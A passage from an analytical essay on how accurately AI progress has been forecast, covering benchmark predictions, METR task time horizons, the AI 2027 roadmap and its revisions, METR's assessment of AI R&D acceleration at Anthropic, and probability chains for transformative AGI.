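| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard original mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

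The final FrontierMath forecast was very accurate because some people responded after OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. The median of the answers submitted before the announcement was lower than 24%, so AI had already passed that earlier forecast for the end of 2025 before the year began.

SWE-bench Verified is the benchmark on which forecasters clearly overestimated progress. They argued that companies were working hard on it and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise. They may also have started from too high a number, o3's reported 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues understood that figure to be o3's best result from five attempts, but the survey counted only a system's first attempt at each problem.

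Forecasts of benchmark scores err in both directions partly because scores tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once only the hardest or faulty questions remain. Todd admits that he had not fully appreciated the early phase, in which a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who add the same number of percentage points each year will predict scores that are too low near the bottom of the range and too high near the top. Forecasts near the top will also be too high if they assume that the fast middle phase will continue.

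The respondents were less accurate about revenue and public opinion than about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the total reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Those who thought human-level AI would arrive by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so accuracy in one-year forecasts doesn't settle which group is right about when it will arrive.

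The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has underestimated progress on most of the questions that can be graded so far. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, his forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was also well above average, but the best system had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. The panel was closer on how much people would use AI at work. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

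### Task time horizons

Benchmarks stop being useful once systems score close to 100%, which now often happens within a year or two. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, has tried to avoid this by using a measure with no upper limit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's task time horizon is the time skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

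To find it, METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. In its usual form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time T is

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When T equals h, the formula gives 50%. The length of task that a system completes 80% of the time is much shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the difference at about two doublings, or a factor of four, which corresponds to β = 1. A system with a horizon of one hour would then be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to 15 minutes.

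In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they thought the pace might have picked up in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

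These figures allow a rough test of the original trend. At one doubling every seven months, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 7 hours in twenty months. The actual horizon was 27 hours, nearly four times as long. The trend would not have reached 27 hours until December 2027, about 13 months too late. Part of the difference could come from the measurement, because METR changed the tasks in between.

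The acceleration began around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* shows the same timing for several other measures. Forecasters in 2025 therefore had to choose between a long-standing slow trend and a recent fast one. Todd often chose a rate between the two, and his forecasts were too low. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still growth of about tenfold a year.

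The time horizon of any single model is very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The test suite had too few long tasks for a narrower estimate. This uncertainty has a smaller effect on forecast dates than the width of the range suggests, since a factor of 13 is under four doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that the chance of success across all task lengths describes a system better than the single length at which that chance is 50%.

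A horizon of 27 hours is harder to interpret for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish real internal research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Under METR's formula with β = 1, a 27-hour horizon implies a success rate of about 90% on a three-hour task, but OpenAI's October figures imply a horizon of only about three hours on its own work.

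In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that METR's trend badly overstates both what AI can do in practice and how fast it is improving. The first claim is strong, because real tasks are messier than test tasks and often lack a clear measure of success. The second is weaker. Naam finds that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend. But by the formula above, the rise in OpenAI's success rates since March implies that task length doubles every four or five months, only a little slower than in METR's trend. At that rate, a tenfold gap in task length between tests and real work amounts to a delay of a year or so. This is a crude calculation from four percentages, and OpenAI's agents may differ from the best models in METR's tests.

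Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. They designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Nobody has a long series of measurements for this sort of work, so forecasters have no trend to extend to predict when AI will choose good research directions.

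### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known overestimates of the period come from prominent individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven predictions, and by September 2026 it had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The site deliberately picks the most publicized predictions and uses AI models to check its verdicts, so its 20% hit rate isn't a reliable estimate for forecasts in general.

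In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years. The number of radiologists in the United States instead grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures don't test Hinton's prediction about how well software would read scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job. But his advice about training only made sense if hospitals would soon need fewer radiologists, and following it would have made the shortage worse.

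The other three misses were about the near future. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Across the industry, AI was writing far less than that by September, although it was not entirely clear whose code he meant. In 2024 Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. His forecast failed on any ordinary reading, because the systems of late 2025 still made mistakes on simple tasks that few adults would make.

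Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents became common tools for programmers in 2025, but few companies could point to a material change in their output. The AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed. Dan Luu would have excluded it, as he does all predictions that something "may" happen.

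The one prediction the site marks as correct shows how coarse such verdicts are. The site credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with predicting the olympiad gold medal in a bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16% and Christiano at 8%. Yudkowsky was closer, but he had not said it would happen, and he would score only slightly better than Christiano under a scoring system based on probabilities.

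Company leaders have reasons to announce early dates, as car makers did with driverless cars, but they also know about systems they haven't released yet. Todd thinks this knowledge has mattered more than most people assume. He suggests that readers could have forecast well by expecting whatever company leaders said would happen in six months to happen in six to 18 months. This rule is a useful correction for forecasts like Amodei's, but Todd worked it out after seeing the results, and nobody has tested it on a fixed list of leaders' statements.

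### Who came closest

Todd published his comparison in October 2026, after rereading his March 2025 article, in which he had argued that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most over those 18 months. Experts came closer but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders expected it to be slightly faster. For three of Todd's own five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too low. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high.

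Todd's ranking of experts above superforecasters agrees with the 2022 tournament, and his general finding agrees with the 2022 researcher survey. However, some features of the comparison make the pattern look stronger than it is. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, and Todd graded them in October. A forecast that a score will reach 32% by December is already too low if the score is 94% in October, but nobody can tell whether a forecast is too high until the deadline passes. The old predictions of human-level AI had the opposite distortion, because only those that set too early a date could be proven wrong.

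The questions also overlap, because FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, the olympiad and the time horizon all depend on the kind of reasoning that improved sharply after 2024. A forecaster who missed that change would be wrong on all of them. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he has a public position to defend. He is open about his own mistakes, but someone who expected slow progress might have given more space to forecasts about radiologists and about agents in the workforce.

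Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. Arb found that the science fiction writers' predictions were less accurate about the economy and culture than about technology, but the AI forecasters avoided the mistake of assuming that better machines would quickly change the economy.

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. But $100 billion is about a third of 1% of the annual output of the United States, and an industry of that size can grow several times faster than predicted and still have little visible effect on national statistics.

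## Dated roadmaps to superintelligence

A few forecasters have gone beyond predicting benchmark scores and written out a whole route to superintelligence, with a date for each step. Their roadmaps mostly have two parts. In the first, AI improves along a measured trend until it can do most of the work of AI research. In the second, AI does this research much faster than people could, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Forecasters can check the first part against new data every few months, but they have hardly any data on the second.

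### Solomonoff, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner

Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the Dartmouth meeting, published an early roadmap, *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence*, in 1985. The first of its six milestones was a general theory of problem solving. The next five were machines: one that could usefully improve itself, one that could read ordinary English and learn from it, one about as good as a person at solving problems in its field, one as capable as the whole community of computer scientists, and one many times more capable than that. Solomonoff also wrote equations for machines that do research and so make later machines cheaper. In these equations, if people kept buying more machines, progress became infinite at a finite date, which he called the infinity point.

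Language models have reached Solomonoff's milestone of reading English and answering questions about it, but nobody built them from a general theory of problem solving, which he had put first. His list named several of the right abilities but was a poor guide to the order in which the work would happen.

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI progress that stops before superintelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) credits the scenario with predicting four things more than a year before ChatGPT: models that write out their reasoning, heavier use of computing to answer each question, sweeping American controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. It also says the scenario got many things wrong. For instance, the scenario predicted that AI would match expert players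 of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was playing at about that level in late 2022. It also predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened to anything like that extent. The four correct predictions are impressive because few people expected any of them in 2021. But Kokotajlo helped pick them out, and the scenario gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a score from it.

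Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, extrapolated the growth of "effective compute" in his essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Effective compute is the computing used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. He estimated that each factor grew about 3.2-fold a year (half an order of magnitude), so effective compute grew about tenfold a year. He judged that this growth had taken AI from the level of a preschool child with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a clever high-school student with GPT-4 in 2023. He thought another jump of the same size by the end of 2027 could plausibly produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. Hundreds of millions of copies of that system might then make ten years of progress in algorithms in a year or less.

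His main date hasn't passed yet. One of his shorter-term extrapolations put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025, and it reached that level around June 2025, a few months late. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the argument, because "a clever high-school student" isn't a point on any scale, whereas effective compute can at least be estimated. GPT-4 knew far more than any student but made mistakes that few students would.

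### The milestones of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed of these roadmaps. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, with supplements that explain the numbers. In the main ending, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027. Many readers mistook the story's date for the median forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was only their most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The medians are later because such AI could not arrive much before 2027 but could easily arrive decades after it.

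The route has four milestones. A superhuman coder does every coding task in AI research as well as the company's best programmer but 30 times faster, and with 5% of its computing power the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. A superhuman AI researcher does the same for the whole research job, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at that job. Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best person at every cognitive task.

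In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate the rest. The "speed-up" is how many times faster AI software improves with the system's help than with people alone. The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value 80% of the time.

| Milestone | Median date | Years of human-only research to the next milestone | Speed-up |
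|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | – | 2,000 |

Almost any outcome this century would fall inside the last range, so the median date of April 2028 gives little information on its own.

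### Dating the superhuman coder

The March 2027 date came mainly from METR's task time horizons. At the start of 2025, the best system could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought it would have to reach a month and a half of human work for a superhuman coder, while Lifland thought it would have to reach ten years.

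They gave about 40% probability to steady doubling and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On the second curve, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

Counting 167 working hours to a month, their central numbers give these waiting times from early 2025:

| Horizon required | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
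| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The forecasters then added a few months for the system to become cheap, and shortened the estimated time because AI would already be helping researchers. Their second method started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and added the estimated time to close the remaining gaps. After allowing for factors outside the models, their medians for the superhuman coder were 2030 and 2028. Three professional forecasters they consulted estimated 2033.

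In the table, the forecasters' disagreement about the required horizon changes the predicted date by more than two years if the doubling time stays constant, but by eight months if it shrinks. In the second case, the horizon is eventually growing so fast that reaching a much higher threshold takes little extra time.

### From coding to superintelligence

For each of the later gaps, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to cross it without AI's help and with a fixed supply of chips. They then worked out how much faster the research would go as AI did more of it. They could not extrapolate from a trend, since no measurements exist of systems beyond the best human researchers.

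Take the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher. They considered four cases:

- The first superhuman coder already is a superhuman researcher, or nearly (15%, 0 years).
- It needs new training exercises that take no more computing than before (25%, about 2 years).
- It needs exercises that take much more computing (30%, about 5 years).
- It needs a scientific advance as well as engineering (30%, about 5 years).

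They summarised these as a 15% chance of no gap at all and otherwise a median of 4 years.

Dividing 4 years by the coder's speed-up of 5 gives 0.8 years, but that is too slow, because the systems improve along the way. Dividing by 25 gives 0.16 years, which is too fast. Their simulation lets the speed-up rise gradually from the lower figure to the higher one. If it rises by the same percentage with every month's worth of human progress, then a gap of H human-only years takes

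(H / m₁) × (1 − m₁/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁) years,

where m₁ is the speed-up at the start and m₂ the speed-up at the end. With H = 4, m₁ = 5 and m₂ = 25, this is 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61 ≈ 0.4 years. The 15% chance of no gap lowers the median of H to about 3.4 years, which brings the answer down to 0.34. Kokotajlo and Lifland report 0.3 years, or about four months, and so the date moves from March to July 2027. The same formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years for the other two gaps, as their simulation does. Altogether, 118 years of human research take about one year.

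The 19 years in the middle row depend on several assumptions. At the 2025 rate of work, researchers would have needed about 10 years to build an automated researcher of median ability and 5 more to build one that matches the best, which increases total effort by a factor of 1.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next milestone as twice as large a step in ability, and assume that equal steps multiply total effort by equal factors. Total effort must therefore grow by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25, from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more. If the 5 years had been 10, the same reasoning would have given 60 years instead of 19.

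The evidence for the speed-ups is thin. One estimate for the superhuman AI researcher multiplied the gains from each way it might help and came to 417, which the two men rejected because it felt too high. Two others came to 26 and 24, so they settled on 25. These two estimates are not independent, although the men found their agreement surprising. Both include a factor of 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best one. That factor comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of the two estimates also relies on five current or former employees of AI companies, whose answers to a similar question ranged from 1.5 to 20.

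Even if errors of that size halved all four speed-ups, every gap would take only twice as long, and superintelligence would follow the superhuman coder by about two years instead of one. A missing idea could cause a much longer delay. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a scientific obstacle at the first gap would take people years but not decades to overcome, judging by the past decade of progress in game-playing AI. If it would have taken people 50 years, the formula gives a delay of five years, and the delay would be longer if a superhuman coder sped up the search for new ideas less than it sped up everything else.

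### A critic in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist, writing under a pseudonym, published a long critique of the first part of the forecast, based on its computer code. He mainly criticized the curve with shrinking doubling times. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ cannot fall below zero, so the total cannot exceed 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon by about the end of 2028, whatever horizon it started from. Another reader had tested this by setting the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

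He also fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Both matched the past about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months. With so little data, the forecast depended mostly on the forecasters' choice of curve, which they justified only briefly. They also gave no range for the 10% shrinkage, although it was among the most influential numbers in the model.

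Another objection was that the supplement showed a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates for that step, which differed considerably from the fit. A further objection was that the assumed effect of AI on research speed, applied to past years, implied that progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate of the help researchers had received from AI was 3–30%.

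Lifland read the critique before publication and agreed with parts of it. He withdrew one argument, put a range on the shrinkage and promised to correct the write-up. He still thought the model was the least bad one available, and argued that publishing it let readers see where the dates came from and gave others something to improve on. The critic replied that a model needs a strong theoretical case or a record of matching data before anyone acts on it. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* has carried a disclaimer since December 2025 that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which amounts to accepting much of the critic's point.

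The critique showed that the dates had weak support, not that they were too early. METR's 27-hour horizon for November 2026 corresponds to roughly 7 hours at an 80% success rate. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the horizon would reach about 5½ hours if it doubled every 4.5 months, and about 12 hours if the doubling time kept shrinking. The result lies between the two, and METR changed its tasks during those twenty months, so it is still unclear which curve is better.

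Most embarrassingly, the critic found that no version of the *AI 2027* model had produced the line on its chart of time horizons. The chart seemed to show the model's forecast, and the authors had shared versions of it as new systems came out, noting that a new result fitted the line. Lifland then plotted actual model runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and agreed that the published chart did not represent them.

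### How 2025 compared with the scenario

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first months with what happened. They estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, and put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, based on preliminary data, and to 70–90% in August.

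| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The graph error makes a large difference to the grade for time horizons. Progress up to February 2026 was 0.66 times as fast as the mistaken line the public saw, which makes the prediction look much too fast. But it was 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model's code, which makes the prediction look almost exactly right.

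Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, as Kurzweil had, but they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and led with one of the less flattering averages. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Their verdict that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule is harder to check. The story described AI agents struggling to find wide use as personal assistants while programmers adopted them quickly. Both happened, but a lenient reader can match many sentences of that kind to real events.

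They found that AI was helping researchers less than they had assumed in the scenario, mainly because they had overestimated how much it was already helping when they wrote it. Their estimate of that help at the end of 2025 was close to what they had originally assumed for the start of the year. Computing grew mostly on schedule, but they doubted, with very wide uncertainty, that any leading company had yet done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If they are right, one of the two factors in Aschenbrenner's calculation paused for a year while AI kept improving.

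In the scenario, the step from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing and staff.

### The revisions

By then they had replaced the original model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

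The new model also has a new first milestone, the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition is easier to picture than the earlier one of 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed, but the change means the dates below are not directly comparable with those of April 2025.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median |
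|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons why the April forecasts had earlier dates. The time horizons of new models had stayed on the fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A threshold that changes with its author's impression of a new model is unreliable, and by August the team distrusted it too.

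Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They came to prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028.

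This measure has a clearer end point but a doubtful starting point. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees had reported about 4 in an internal survey. The same calculation gives May 2029 when it starts from 1.2 and September 2027 when it starts from 4. That 20-month spread is still much smaller than the time-horizon method's. METR's note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) found that one uncertain number, the rate at which successive doublings get easier, could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The physicist had found the same weakness in the original.

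### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed a measurement that nobody outside the companies had been able to make before. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. The team wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI.

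The blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's index of its combined benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025.

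These are the best available figures, but they are rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI has improved most. The share due to AI is a judgement based partly on employees' self-reports.

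Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing it could help other developers go faster. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much". KSL also reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, even though companies have reasons to exaggerate their progress.

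### Back to 2027

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. By their current definition, a company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also put a 35–65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028.

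They calculated that METR's findings imply that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical one. Taking 80% of the index's acceleration gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7). By their estimate, this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's numbers, had given a less than 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up that large by November.

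To get new dates, they kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7 speed-up. These runs had a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the forecast later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering is a sound way to use new evidence if the model is roughly right. But when over 96% of runs don't match the evidence, the forecast rests on unusual combinations of assumptions that nobody had much reason to examine before. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error and reached no strong conclusion.

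The agreement between methods is also weaker than it looks. METR's report was the biggest influence on the new forecasts, and several of the other extrapolations also use Anthropic's data. If the true acceleration at Anthropic is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up is only about 1.3, which would be much closer to what the August model predicted.

The swings show that the model's central dates are fragile. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years in under three months, after one report about one company. A plan based on the August median needed to allow for an error of at least that size. The wide ranges were more useful than the medians. In August, for example, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

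Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something important, so the revisions are not evidence of carelessness. The dates moved later once and then earlier three times, a pattern that would be suspicious in a long series but is unremarkable in four changes. One surprise with a 4% probability is weak evidence of poor calibration.

The return to 2027 only partly vindicates the original roadmap, because its time-horizon curve remains as doubtful as before. But the team delayed its dates in December 2025 largely because it had come to expect less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's evidence suggests that AI has helped a lot, so the original assumption may have been closer to the truth than its replacement.

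Others who follow the same evidence are less sure about 2027. In a reply to the November forecasts, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50%, and noted that on an exponential path small differences in acceleration shift the dates a lot. The forecasts also assume that nobody substantially slows AI down on purpose, and in September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to do so. If companies or governments agree to a slowdown and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

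### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI's roadmap has only two dated steps, the research intern by September 2026 and the automated AI researcher by March 2028. When the company announced that it had met the first target, Fortune (2026) noted that it had done so by its own metrics. Its definition of an intern is also loose. The tasks must include some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but OpenAI did not specify a required success rate.

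OpenAI published a good deal of evidence that its researchers rely on such systems. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agents a day at customer prices. Fewer people came to some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

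The same evidence shows that the intern needs human help. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Human interns also need supervision, so a lenient grader can accept OpenAI's claim, though a strict one would want to know how often the system completes tasks lasting several days.

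OpenAI's building the intern on time is modest evidence that it can plan 11 months ahead. The researcher is due 18 months after the intern and needs the abilities that the intern has shown least, such as deciding what to work on. OpenAI describes the researcher as a system that works under human supervision. That is a much weaker requirement than a superhuman AI researcher that could replace the whole human staff, which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, before OpenAI's date for the weaker system. If they are right, OpenAI will probably beat its target by several months.

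## The probability and timing of a chain of steps

Every roadmap to superintelligence needs several things to happen. Solomonoff listed six milestones, Kokotajlo and colleagues four, and OpenAI two. A roadmap can be unlikely as a whole even when every step looks plausible, and readers can miss this because they naturally judge one step at a time.

### Multiplying along the chain

If a goal needs both A and B, its probability is

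P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability of B given that A has happened. For a longer chain, each new factor is the probability of the next step given that all the earlier ones have succeeded:

P(all n steps) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ … Sₙ₋₁).

This rule is exact. It gives these totals when every factor has the same value:

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | 3 steps | 6 steps | 10 steps |
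|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 70% | 34% | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

A plan with ten steps that are each 90% likely is therefore more likely to fail than succeed. Each step would need a probability of about 93% for the whole plan to have an even chance.

The condition "given the earlier ones" matters because the steps' separate probabilities don't determine the probability that the whole plan succeeds. Suppose each of ten steps, considered alone, has a 90% chance of success. If all the failures have one common cause, the steps fail together and the plan succeeds 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, their 10% chances of failure add up to 100%, so the plan always fails. Depending on how the failures overlap, the plan's chance of success can be anywhere from 0% to 90%.

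### Ten factors for 2043

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders applied the product rule to AI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest and used its demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They called this "transformative AGI". Each probability below is the chance that a step succeeds by 2043, given that the steps above it have succeeded.

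| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
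| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The running cost reduces the combined probability more than any other factor. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the amount of computing they thought a human brain does to estimate that a human-equivalent system would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. The cost therefore had to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000.

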